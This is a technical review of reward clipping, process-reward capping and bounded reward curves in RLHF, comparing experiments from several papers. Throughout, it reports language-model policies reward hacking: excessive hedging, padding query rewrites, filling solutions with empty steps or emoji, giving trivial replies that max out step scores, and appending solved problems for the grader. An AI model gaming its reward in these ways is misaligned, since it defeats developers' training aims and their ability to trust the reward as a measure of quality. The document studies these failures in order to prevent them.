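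They sampled responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and sorted them into four categories by whether they were correct or wrong and whether they were confident or hedged. They then built two kinds of preference pairs. In primary pairs, the preferred response was correct and the rejected one was wrong, but both had the same tone. In secondary pairs, the preferred response was hedged and the rejected one was confident, but both were correct or both were wrong.

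One training set contained 90% primary pairs and 10% secondary pairs, and the other contained 80% and 20%. The team trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on each, starting from the same Llama model. Correctness dominated both sets, but the team expected hedging to be easier to learn and exploit.

No pair compared a confident correct response with a hedged wrong one, so the comparisons did not determine how large the bonus for hedging should be relative to the bonus for correctness. If the reward score is the sum of the two bonuses, both can keep growing during training and keep improving the fit to the data. Their relative size then depends on how quickly the reward model learns each preference, and doubling the share of hedging pairs presumably makes it learn the preference for hedging faster.

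The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO against raw, clipped and clustered scores, and averaged the results over three runs. Clustering replaces each score with the rank of the group of similar scores it belongs to.

| Scores used in training | 90–10 mixture | 80–20 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Correctness rose at first, then declined without obvious over-optimisation | Correctness rose at first, then fell as hedging became excessive |
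| Clipped | Performed well | "Disastrous" |
| Clustered | Preserved correctness with modest hedging | Preserved correctness and curbed hedging |

A riddle about something that is easy to get into but hard to get out of illustrates the failure under raw scores. After 32 steps on the 80–20 mixture, the policy trained on raw scores suggested a nightclub and a bar before answering that it was "most likely a Casino". By step 112, its reply contained phrases such as "You may be a mystery but you can guess possibly due to". The policy trained on clustered scores also answered that it was a casino, but hedged less, and gave the same reply at step 112 as at step 64.

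Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that when the exploitable preference carries more weight, clipping may "cannibalize the primary reward" instead of containing the exploit. This matches the previous table, where a ceiling did little harm when hedging earned 1 point and much more when it earned 4. Clipping failed on one mixture and worked on the other, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. For example, the team did not vary the clipping level while holding the mixture fixed, which would have shown whether a higher ceiling prevented the failure.

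The explanation also depends on the type of clipping, which the paper describes only as "clipping the 20% of tail rewards" in its list of methods for the benchmark test. The appendices add no detail. The phrase could mean 10% at each end or 20% at each end, and the percentiles could be calculated from the outputs for one prompt, a whole batch or a fixed sample. If they are calculated from current outputs, the ceiling rises as the policy's scores rise, so there is no fixed limit for hedging to reach.

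Percentile clipping can also harm the main goal by reducing the reward for achieving it. Suppose hedging earns 2 points and correctness earns 4, and a hard prompt yields eight outputs: four confident wrong answers scoring 0, three hedged wrong answers scoring 2 and one confident correct answer scoring 4. Clipping at the group's 10th and 90th percentiles, with standard interpolation, lowers the correct answer's score to 2.6 and leaves the others unchanged. The correct answer's lead over the hedged wrong answers shrinks from 2 points to 0.6, while the hedged answers still lead the confident wrong answers by 2.

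Under GRPO, clipping raises the hedged wrong answers' share of the group's total positive advantage from 45% to 65%. The correct answer, which receives the rest, loses share because it is rare on this prompt and percentile clipping lowers any rare high score. This would explain a failure at 80–20 at least as well as a fixed ceiling would, but telling the two explanations apart would require the raw scores from the training runs.

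The evidence comes from one base model, one training algorithm and two mixtures, but it is the most direct demonstration here that clipping can work against a mild spurious preference and fail against a stronger one of the same kind.

### An exploit far below the ceiling

Some exploits score well below the ceiling. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a system at TikTok that rewrites search queries. When someone searches just after watching a video, a 7-billion-parameter language model uses the video as context to rewrite the query and make the person's intention clearer.

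The reward for a rewrite is roughly its relevance to videos that people clicked on, divided by its relevance to videos that people saw and ignored. TikTok's search-relevance model supplies the relevance scores, and the reward function clips the ratio to between 0.05 and 20.

During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer each week while the reward measures kept improving. The policy had learned to append clauses mentioning several things the person might have meant. The relevance model gives slightly higher scores when keywords overlap, and the clicked videos typically covered more topics than the ignored ones, so the extra clauses raised the numerator of the ratio more than the denominator. Many rewrites also exceeded the 30-token limit, but the relevance model received only the text before the cutoff, so the excess did not lower the reward.

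In a later controlled test, the average reward was about 1.3. The ceiling of 20 was about 15 times that, so it did not affect the exploit. The ceiling is presumably there to cap very large ratios when the denominator is close to zero.

A much tighter ceiling would not have been a good remedy, because the exploit seems to have relied on small gains. A ceiling low enough to remove an advantage of a few per cent would also have given a large share of ordinary rewrites the same reward. The team instead fixed the problem with a mild penalty on length and truncation. Under the published settings, a rewrite that hits the 30-token limit loses about 3% of its reward. When the team retrained the model on the same week of data with and without the penalty, the penalty reduced the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38% and the average length from 27.6 tokens to 22.9.

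The training method made small reward gains especially valuable. For each query, the system sampled 30 rewrites and trained on preference pairs that matched the two highest-reward rewrites against the two lowest, as long as the gap in reward exceeded a set margin. Beyond that margin, the size of the gap didn't matter. GRPO can have a similar effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

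### Settling on the threshold

Clipping should also leave many outputs with raw scores close to the ceiling. Raising a score past the ceiling earns no extra reward, and the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy, whose outputs mostly score lower.

Che and colleagues observed this kind of settling in a simulation with a different clip. A model answers each question and reports a confidence p between 0 and 1. It earns 1 − (Y − p)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a version of the Brier score, which is highest on average when p equals the true chance of being correct. After training, the system shows an answer only if p exceeds a threshold, set here to 0.75.

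Che and colleagues tested whether it is safe to stop training a model's confidence below the threshold of 0.75, where its answers are never shown. They made the score constant for every confidence report below 0.75. The model started out overconfident, so the score at first lowered its confidence towards the true values. Once a report dropped below 0.75, the score no longer affected it, and a separate term that kept the parameters near their starting values raised it again.

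When this second force was moderate, the learned confidence ended at 0.7499. When the force was strong, the confidence stayed above 0.75 and the system showed answers it should have withheld. At every strength the team tried, decisions based on the clipped score were no better than those based on the unclipped score, and sometimes worse.

The simulation has no reward model to exploit, and its clip flattens the score below a threshold on the model's confidence instead of above a ceiling on the reward. Its behaviour at the edge of the flat region still carries over to reward clipping, because in both cases one force disappears there and an opposing one remains.

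The formula for the best capped policy more directly predicts how raw scores are distributed around the ceiling. Suppose that raw scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the ceiling is 2 and β is 0.25. Without a ceiling, the best policy's raw scores are normal with mean 4, and 84% of them exceed 3. With the ceiling, only 3% exceed 3, and 73% fall between 1.5 and 2.5, compared with 6% under the reference policy.

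A limited search found no published measurement of outputs piling up at a reward model's ceiling. Even a clear pile-up would not prove exploitation, because good answers also reach the ceiling. In the padding example, 99.7% of the capped policy's outputs have a raw score of exactly 3 as β approaches 0, and two thirds of these are padded. Telling exploits from good answers would require human ratings or a check for known tricks, such as making answers longer.

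The closest available figure comes from *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which examined why adding newly collected prompts failed to improve RLHF. Its rewards run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means the model's output is as good as a reference answer. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, although the reference answers were supposed to be close to optimal. The paper takes this as a sign that the reward model could not reliably distinguish real improvement from reward hacking, and it began training on prompts with lower scores, which it considers harder to exploit. The 90% figure does not show how many scores were near the ceiling of 1.

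## Capping the score of each reasoning step

When a reward model gives each output a single score, a ceiling on the score is also a ceiling on the total reward. Training on mathematics and other reasoning tasks often uses a process reward model instead, which scores every step of a solution. The reward is then the sum of the step scores, and the policy controls the number of steps. If each step's score is capped at 1, the total reward for a solution with K steps can still reach K.

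### Points for empty steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and a process reward model added a score between 0 and 1 for each step. After one pass through the training data, accuracy on the MATH benchmark had fallen from 24.90% to 11.16%, and the solutions had filled up with short steps that did not help solve the problems.

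One problem asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The policy began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 although they contain no mathematics. Later steps shrank to single words and emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The rewards added up to 146.42. Since a step earns at most 1 point and a correct answer earns 5, the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

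The process reward model gave the emptiest steps low scores, but any score above zero adds to the sum, so 42 empty steps at 0.12 points each outweigh a correct answer. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 didn't prevent the padding either.

The labels used to train the process reward model may explain some of the high scores. Gao and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model continue each partial solution eight times and labelled the latest step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing to correct work leaves the problem as solvable as before, so this rule tends to label such a step correct.

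### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Write r_k for the score of step k in a solution with K steps. The first remedy, Clip, replaces the score with

min(r_k − η, 0),

where η is a chosen threshold. A step that scores η or more earns nothing, and a poorer step loses the amount by which it falls short. With a suitable η, most steps earn exactly 0.

Clip is the same as min(r_k, η) − η, which caps each step's score at η and then subtracts η. The subtraction is essential because without it, each extra step could still raise the total by as much as η. With one score per output, subtracting η would leave the best policy unchanged, but here a solution with K steps loses K · η, so the subtraction changes which solution is best.

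The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with the difference between its own score and the next one:

- r_k − r_(k+1) for steps before the second-to-last,
- r_(K−1) for the second-to-last step,
- 0 for the last step, which the reward for a correct answer already covers.

When these rewards are added up, each score after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

(r_1 − r_2) + (r_2 − r_3) + … + r_(K−1) = r_1.

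The total equals the first step's score, no matter how many steps follow. Gao and colleagues combine the two remedies by applying Clip first and then taking differences between the clipped scores.

Suppose a ten-step solution has nine steps that score 0.9, including the first, and one that scores 0.6. Inserting 90 filler steps before the final answer extends it to 100 steps. The process reward model might mistakenly score each filler step 0.9, or it might score each only 0.2. The table gives the total step reward with η = 0.8, excluding the 5 points for a correct answer.

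| Rule | 10 steps | 100 steps, filler at 0.9 | 100 steps, filler at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 8.7 | 89.7 | 26.7 |
| Plain ceiling, min(r, 0.8) | 7.8 | 79.8 | 25.8 |
| Clip | −0.2 | −0.2 | −54.2 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain ceiling barely helps. Clip gives convincing filler no reward and penalizes weak filler, but it has no lower bound, which encourages the model to write fewer steps. Twenty genuine steps that score 0.7 each lose 2 points in total, while the same work written as one step scoring 0.7 loses only 0.1.

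In PPO, the credit for a step depends on the rewards from that step onward. Under Delta, these rewards sum to r_k plus the reward for a correct answer, so each step gets credit for its own score but not for later scores, as Gao and colleagues prove. The last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. If the policy could finish but instead adds a step that scores 0.9, that step's return is 0.9 higher than the return from finishing, provided the answer is still correct. The previous step's reward falls by 0.9, which keeps the total fixed, but PPO doesn't include that loss in the new step's return. Applying Clip first removes this incentive to delay finishing, because clipped scores are never positive.

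Delta resembles potential-based shaping, an older technique that adds the next state's value minus the current one's to the reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these differences add the same constant to every policy's return from a given starting point, so no policy can gain by revisiting the same states. This guarantee doesn't apply to Delta, because Delta subtracts in the opposite direction and its total depends on a first step that the policy writes. The guarantee may not fully apply even to methods that subtract in the standard direction. *TACO* (2026), which rewards useful tool calls this way, treats the theorem behind the guarantee only as a supporting argument, partly because GRPO normalises the rewards afterwards.

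Gao and colleagues also tested simpler remedies on solutions that they padded by hand with lines such as "Step done." Subtracting a constant penalty for each step still left some padded solutions with a higher return than the original, because an added step raises the return whenever its score exceeds the penalty. Dividing the total by the number of steps failed when they repeated the last sentence often enough, because each repetition that scores above the average raises it.

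### Accuracy after training

The next table shows accuracy on MATH. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, while sampling draws tokens according to their probabilities. The figures for raw step scores come from the first of five epochs, because later epochs were worse. The other trained models completed all five.

| Reward in training | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
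| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correct answer + raw step scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Correct answer + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Clip alone prevented the collapse, but under greedy decoding it solved 14 fewer of the 5,000 MATH test problems than training that rewarded only correct answers. Delta solved 5 more than that baseline. Gao and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs, so neither difference means much. The combined method had a more substantial lead of 43 problems. Standardising the step scores instead of bounding their sum only delayed the collapse: greedy accuracy was 29.66% after two epochs and 12.36% after five.

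The evidence for step scores is stronger under sampling, where Clip gained 1.35 points over rewarding correct answers alone. The team also tried the combined method on five other Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six, sampling accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points compared with the correct-answer reward alone. Greedy accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.9 points in five and fell by 0.4 in one. For Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts was 61.70% with or without the step scores, so they seem to have made this model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

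### Other bounds, other exploits

Later work has confirmed the diagnosis and mostly moved on to other remedies. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that training on summed step scores collapsed by step 25, even when some problems also carried a reward for correct answers. In their method, PURE, a solution is worth only as much as its worst step:

min(r_1, r_2, …, r_K).

Adding steps to a solution can never raise its minimum step score. In the worked example, the minimum is 0.6 for the ten-step solution, stays at 0.6 with convincing filler, and drops to 0.2 with weak filler.

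With this rule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% on five mathematics benchmarks when training used step scores alone, and 48.3% when it used correct answers alone. Combining step scores with known answers for a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%, 5 points more than correct answers alone. Nearly all of that lead comes from one small contest set, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% compared with 60.0%. The average lead on the other four benchmarks is 0.6 points. Cheng and colleagues compared the minimum with a plain sum, not with Clip or Delta.

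Bounding the total score removes the reward for padding, but it leaves easy ways to reach the bound. Around training step 270, policies trained only on PURE's step scores began to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to return nothing. The process reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so a harmless opening scores well even if the solution ends there.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) reports the same failure with a different process reward model and GRPO. This training run also used the minimum step score and gave no reward for correct answers. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy dropped to 0%. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is the maximum.

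Gao and colleagues' setup is less exposed to this, because a correct answer earns 5 points and Delta's step rewards add at most 1. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable. But when they doubled the step rewards in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365, after the answer checker had begun to accept long, highly repetitive solutions as correct.

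Averaging is another way to bound the total, and *PRPO* (2026) describes adding the average step score to the reward for a correct answer as common practice. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found that policies exploited rewards by writing either too many steps or too few. One reward gave 40% of its weight to the fraction of correct steps, and policies split simple operations into many small steps, which made each mistake count for less. A single wrong step leaves 90% correct in a ten-step solution and 99% in a hundred-step one. Another reward divided each step's points by the number of steps, and policies put the whole solution into a single step to earn the full amount at once.

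Rahman and colleagues did better with a process reward model that writes out its reasoning about each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Using only the verdict as the reward, they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. This reward doesn't depend on the number of steps, and an empty reply is unlikely to pass. The method still needed strict format rules because, without them, policies appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved, and the reward model graded that instead.

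*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent parallel to Clip. A stronger model finds the first mistake in each wrong solution, and everything from that mistake on gets a negative advantage. A coefficient λ sets how much positive credit the correct part before the mistake receives. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was highest when that part received no positive credit.

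| Credit for the correct part (λ) | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.66% | 1,506 |
| 0.5 | 64.67% | 1,481 |
| 1 | 63.98% | 1,959 |

With full credit, a policy can raise its reward by lengthening the correct part of its solution before it reaches the hard step. Setting λ to 0 has much the same effect as Clip's reward of zero for acceptable steps, since training penalises errors without rewarding each correct step. All three settings beat ordinary GRPO, which reached 61.68%.

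Step rewards also require extra computation, which none of these accuracy figures include. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each solution at five fixed positions and used the policy to generate several continuations from each cut. They used the share that reached the right answer to estimate the chance of success at that point, and rewarded each segment by the change in that estimate. Because they fixed the number of cuts, adding steps couldn't increase the number of rewards.

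With Qwen2.5-1.5B, training with this reward scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. It scored 14.3 points lower than GRPO with equal token budgets and 7.8 points lower with equal training time. A learned process reward model, such as the one Gao and colleagues used, avoids sampling continuations during policy training. However, *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes learned models as more open to exploitation than estimates from sampled continuations.

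## Training experiments with hard and gradual ceilings

When a reward model gives one score to a whole response, a ceiling on that score also limits the total reward, because the policy can't collect more by taking extra steps. Several teams have trained policies with such ceilings, and their results seem to conflict. One team found that a well-chosen hard ceiling helped. Another found that a fixed ceiling reduced exploitation, while a moving one left the policy as broken as having no ceiling. The results are easier to reconcile when we consider whether the ceiling stays in place, how strong the KL penalty is, and which algorithm uses the capped score.

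### A sweep over thresholds

*ODIN* trained Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, with PPO against a reward model built from 22,065 human comparisons. It clipped scores to between −c and c, with c set to 2, 4 or infinity (no clipping). It also varied the learning rate, the KL coefficient, PPO's own clipping range and the number of responses collected between rounds of updates. The full grid has 324 combinations, but not every run with the smallest KL coefficient was completed.

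GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with Vicuna's answers, judging each pair in both orders. The win score is 50 + 100 × (wins − losses)/300, so 50 means equal wins and losses. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, and a policy that exploits its reward model also tends to write them, so a high win score could reflect padding. The team therefore plotted win score against average length and compared the best policies at each length.

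At lengths close to Vicuna's average of 220 tokens, PPO with a suitable c reached higher win scores than PPO without clipping. The gain appears only in a plot, and it may be partly luck, since the plot highlights the best of many runs and win scores from 300 comparisons are noisy. If half the comparisons are ties, the standard error of a single win score is about 4 points. For comparison, the team attributes a gain of about 2.5 points to a tighter PPO clipping range.

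They also tried clipping with ReMax, an algorithm that has no critic. ReMax samples one answer, generates another by always choosing the most likely next token, and uses the difference between their rewards as the advantage. A suitable c also helped ReMax, but c = 1 hindered learning. The paper attributes this to aggressive clipping, which keeps the policy from pursuing answers with higher rewards. For example, if the sampled answer scores 4 and the baseline answer scores 1.5, both are clipped to 1, and the advantage is zero apart from the KL penalty. Poor answers that score −4 and −1.5 also tie, because both are clipped to −1.

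Reward clipping also changed the effect of other settings. Without it, a larger KL coefficient limited how much longer answers became, but kept the policy close to Vicuna and lowered its win score. With it, the coefficient made little difference among policies whose answers were about as long as Vicuna's. A tighter PPO clipping range helped when rewards were unclipped, but with clipped rewards, ranges of 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2. The team concluded that reward clipping needs careful tuning and found no simple rule for it.

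They preferred to repair the reward model. The original model picked the better of two answers 86.8% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 39.3% of the time when it was shorter. A ceiling can't remove a bias like this, because it affects scores throughout the range. The team trained a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for everything else, and discarded the length output during policy training. When responses averaged 210 tokens or more, the resulting policies beat the tuned baselines, some of which used clipping or a length penalty.

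### A fixed ceiling and a moving one

Fu and colleagues tested two kinds of hard ceiling and got opposite results. They used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Their reward model correctly predicted about 70% of held-out preferences. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model, which had already been fine-tuned on example answers.

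With raw scores, the policy's output degenerated within one epoch (one pass through the prompts). When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and defence, the policy wrote text that began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads".

The fixed ceiling, min(r, 5.0), reduced exploitation in runs of two epochs. Lowering the ceiling had a similar effect to raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the average raw score and raised the win rate. In the team's other runs, with raw scores and with three of the other reward treatments, exploitation began once the average score reached about 6. A ceiling of 5 may have helped because it removes the incentive to score that high.

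The moving ceiling clipped each score to within one standard deviation of a running mean. The next table compares it with several other treatments after one epoch. The win rate is measured against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts and adjusted for answer length. MT-Bench tests models on two-turn conversations, which DeepSeek-V3 graded from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
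|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.00% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.10% | 1.93 |
| Moving clip | 0.00% | 1.26 |
| Standardised score | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56% | 4.82 |
| Min-max scaling | 66.98% | 4.88 |
| Centred sigmoid (PAR) | 70.81% | 5.06 |

The moving clip did not protect against exploitation. Its policy wrote answers more than three times as long as the starting model's, even though the training code subtracted 0.01 points for every token beyond 300. Repairing the reward model by training it with the method from *ODIN* didn't help here either, and that policy's win rate was also 0.00%. Fu and colleagues did not include the fixed ceiling in this comparison, so the table doesn't show how the fixed ceiling compares with PAR.

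### How a moving ceiling gives way

The moving clip may have failed because its ceiling rises with the average score, although this is an inference from the formula that the experiment did not test. Suppose that scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the ceiling at 1. Outputs above the ceiling gain nothing by scoring higher, but most outputs are below it, so training still raises the average. When the average reaches 5, the ceiling is at 6 if the standard deviation is still 1. If scores are roughly normally distributed, about 16% of outputs exceed the ceiling at every stage. The clip removes the extra reward for outliers, but a score that is an outlier early in training becomes ordinary later, when the ceiling is higher.

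A running mean with a long memory keeps the ceiling low for longer. Suppose it gives equal weight to all past outputs and the average score has risen steadily from 0 to 6. The running mean is then 3, and the running standard deviation is 2 because it includes the variation from the rise. The ceiling is therefore 5, and most current outputs are clipped to the same score. But their raw scores of around 6 keep raising the running mean. If scores stay at 6 for as long as they took to get there, the ceiling rises to about 6.7, and the average output is below it again.

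The result for standardised scores fits this explanation. Standardising subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation, which sets no ceiling. The policy trained on these scores ended up in almost the same state as the one trained with the moving clip.

Min-max scaling also moves with the scores, but it did far better over one epoch. It gives each output the reward

(r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min),

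where r_min and r_max are the running minimum and maximum. It may have worked because it makes the reward small in comparison with the KL penalty. If scores have ranged from −10 to 10, a point of raw score is worth only 0.05. Fu and colleagues give 0.005 as their KL coefficient, which under this scaling restrains the policy as much as a coefficient of 0.1 would with raw scores. That is the same value that helped in their runs with raw scores. The protection didn't last, however, and min-max scaling failed to hold up when training continued for a second epoch.

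### Curves that flatten gradually

A gradual ceiling shrinks the reward for each further point of reward model score instead of cutting it off at a threshold. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived one such curve by defining a good output as one that people would prefer to a reference output for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an output is good is σ(r − r_ref), where r is its score and r_ref is the reference output's score.

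They wanted a policy that multiplies each output's starting probability by the probability that the output is good. The best policy for a reward u multiplies it by exp(u/β), up to a constant. With β = 1, the reward that produces the desired policy is therefore

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

A smaller β makes the policy favour good outputs more strongly.

For example, suppose one output would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, people would see little difference between the two outputs. With raw scores and β = 1, the best policy still raises the second output's probability ten times as much as the first's. With the log-sigmoid, the best policy raises the second's probability only 1.01 times as much.

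Fu and colleagues drop the logarithm and average over M reference outputs from the starting model:

reward = (1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_ref,m).

This average is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the output to one of the references, so the team named the method Preference As Reward (PAR). They used ten references by default, but a single reference worked about as well.

| Raw score minus reference score | Log-sigmoid reward | PAR reward |
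|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5.01 | 0.007 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.500 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.881 |
| 5 | −0.007 | 0.993 |
| 10 | −0.00005 | 0.99995 |

The log-sigmoid and PAR curves both level off above the reference. Well below it, the log-sigmoid falls by almost one point for each point the raw score drops, so training strongly discourages very poor outputs. PAR has a floor of 0 and changes fastest around the reference, where the policy starts.

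Unlike a hard ceiling, PAR preserves the order of all outputs, so some of the incentive to reach extreme scores survives. The best policy depends on differences in reward divided by β. With β = 0.005, it favours an output that scores 10 points above the reference over one that scores 5 above by a factor of 3.8, relative to their starting probabilities. For outputs 5 and 3 points above the reference, the factor is about 3,450. A hard ceiling at 3 points above the reference would make both factors 1.

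Where the reward curve is steepest matters, as well as whether it is bounded. Fu and colleagues also tried σ(3(x − 3)), where x is the lead over the reference. This reward also lies between 0 and 1, but its slope is only 0.0004 at x = 0 and rises to 0.75 at x = 3. PAR's slope is 0.25 at x = 0 and falls to 0.045 at x = 3. The shifted curve therefore gives very little reward for early improvements and a lot for raising scores that are already high. The policy trained with it had lower win rates at first and exploited the reward model later.

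### Why the reference score matters

Bradley–Terry scores have no meaningful zero, which is necessary for a curve that flattens at a particular score. Centring provides one for each prompt by subtracting a reference score.

Suppose that typical and excellent answers to one prompt score 8 and 10, while answers of the same quality to another prompt score −3 and −1. Without centring, the sigmoid turns the first pair into 0.9997 and 0.99995 and the second into 0.05 and 0.27. The first prompt would have almost no effect on training, although the gap between its scores is just as large. If the typical answer's score is subtracted first, the sigmoid turns both pairs into 0.50 and 0.88.

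Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately. Centring alone made no difference, as expected from the formula for the best policy. The log-sigmoid alone, which is equivalent to using a reference score of 0 for every prompt, did worse than raw scores. Fu and colleagues also found that a sigmoid without references performed significantly worse than PAR with one reference.

The reference level also matters. If it is too low, the reward saturates before the policy has improved much, and if it is too high, the curve is almost a straight line over the scores the policy can reach. When training for helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference to the 85th percentile of the scores, which they estimated from 64 responses per prompt sampled from the starting model. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that".

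### Comparing policies at equal KL

The two teams got different results with the log-sigmoid. Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO for 20,000 steps, using several KL coefficients, and compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. At every distance, the policies trained with the log-sigmoid had higher win rates than those trained with raw scores. This held whether the judge was a larger reward model or a larger PaLM 2 model.

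At equal KL, the log-sigmoid policies also received fewer very high and very low scores. They less often used two known tricks, formatting answers as lists and advising people to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, however, the log-sigmoid policy was slightly worse than the starting model on the length-controlled measure after one epoch.

The strength of the KL penalty may explain part of the difference. In their log-sigmoid helpfulness runs, Wang and colleagues used KL coefficients no smaller than about 0.02, four times the 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used. With its reference at the 85th percentile, the log-sigmoid also rewards improvements to most early outputs almost as much as the raw score does, so a weak KL penalty restrains the policy only slightly more than it would with raw scores.

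A one-point increase in raw score raises the PAR reward by at most 0.25, so the same KL coefficient restrains the policy at least four times as strongly under PAR as with raw scores. Some of PAR's lead in the table may come from this extra restraint rather than the shape of its curve. Comparing PAR with raw and log-sigmoid rewards at equal KL would separate the two effects.

### Scores that stop tracking quality

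Fu and colleagues also checked how well the reward model predicted the judge's verdicts during training by comparing the preference score σ(r − r_ref) with the win rate from DeepSeek-V3. The two agreed well at first, but the win rate dropped suddenly once the preference score passed about 0.8.

A preference score of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference. PAR's curve is still steep there, with a slope of 0.16 against a maximum of 0.25. Two fifths of the possible rise in reward, from 0.5 at the reference to 1, lies above 0.8. PAR therefore slows the policy's move into the unreliable range but doesn't block it. In the experiments, the PAR policy's preference score stayed low enough to avoid the sudden drop, and its win rate held up through a second epoch. PAR also resisted exploitation in a one-epoch run on a second dataset. The team accepts that exploitation may be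 unavoidable if training continues indefinitely.

Slowing the policy down didn't raise its peak quality. When the team picked the checkpoint with the highest win rate from each run, the length-controlled win rates were almost the same:

| Reward used in training | Best checkpoint | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 70.48% | 0.10% |
| Moving clip | 70.55% | 0.00% |
| Log-sigmoid | 72.24% | 47.56% |
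| Min-max scaling | 68.95% | 66.98% |
| PAR | 69.43% | 70.81% |

Even the runs that collapsed produced good policies for a while, and PAR mainly made that period last longer. A developer with a reliable judge could stop the raw-score run early and get a policy about as good as PAR's, so the longer period matters most to developers who can't measure true quality often enough to stop at the right time.

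All these win rates depend on AI judges, which may share some of the reward models' biases. *ODIN* includes a study with eight student raters, but they compared its repaired reward model against a length penalty, not clipped rewards against unclipped ones. The policies are also small, with at most 7 billion parameters where the papers give a size. A more capable policy might find exploits faster, or might start with good answers that already score near the ceiling.

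### Extreme scores and the critic

Bounding the reward removes the incentive to find extreme scores. It also makes the critic easier to train, and that alone could reduce exploitation.

Fu and colleagues' loss curves show a much steadier critic with PAR than with raw scores. They support this with a theorem about the return, the sum of rewards that the critic tries to predict. If each token's reward is between −1 and 1 and is weighted γ times as much as the one before it, with γ below 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². But their PPO runs used γ = 1, which makes this limit infinite.

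A simpler argument does cover those runs. The score arrives only once, at the final token, so under PAR it contributes between 0 and 1 to the return, and the variance of that contribution is at most 1/4. With scores clipped to between −5 and 5, the variance is at most 25. Clipping with min(r, 5.0) puts no general limit on the variance, because it leaves very low scores unchanged.

A second theorem states that the sigmoid has the lowest variance among rewards whose average for each output is σ(r − r_ref). Raw and clipped scores have different averages, so the theorem doesn't show that PAR has less variance than either.

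In robot control, researchers can study the critic without a reward model that a policy could exploit. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) used PPO to teach simulated robots to reach a target position and stay there. The reward was a known formula that subtracted a weight times the robot's squared speed. In some runs, they replaced the squared speed with min(squared speed, 4). The next table gives results at a weight of 1 for the Pendubot, a two-link arm that must balance upright, and the Franka, a seven-joint robot arm.

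| Robot and reward | Time held at target | Critic's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pendubot, uncapped | 0.018 s | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot, capped | 5.72 s | 1,040 |
| Franka, uncapped | 0.008 s | 1,090 |
| Franka, capped | 9.46 s | 149 |

With the cap, the critic's error on the Pendubot fell about 25,000-fold, while the average value it had to predict shrank less than fourfold. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to rare moments of very high speed, which incur huge penalties that dominate a squared error. The table's figures come from one training run per setting, but the cap also restored much of the lost performance across five runs.

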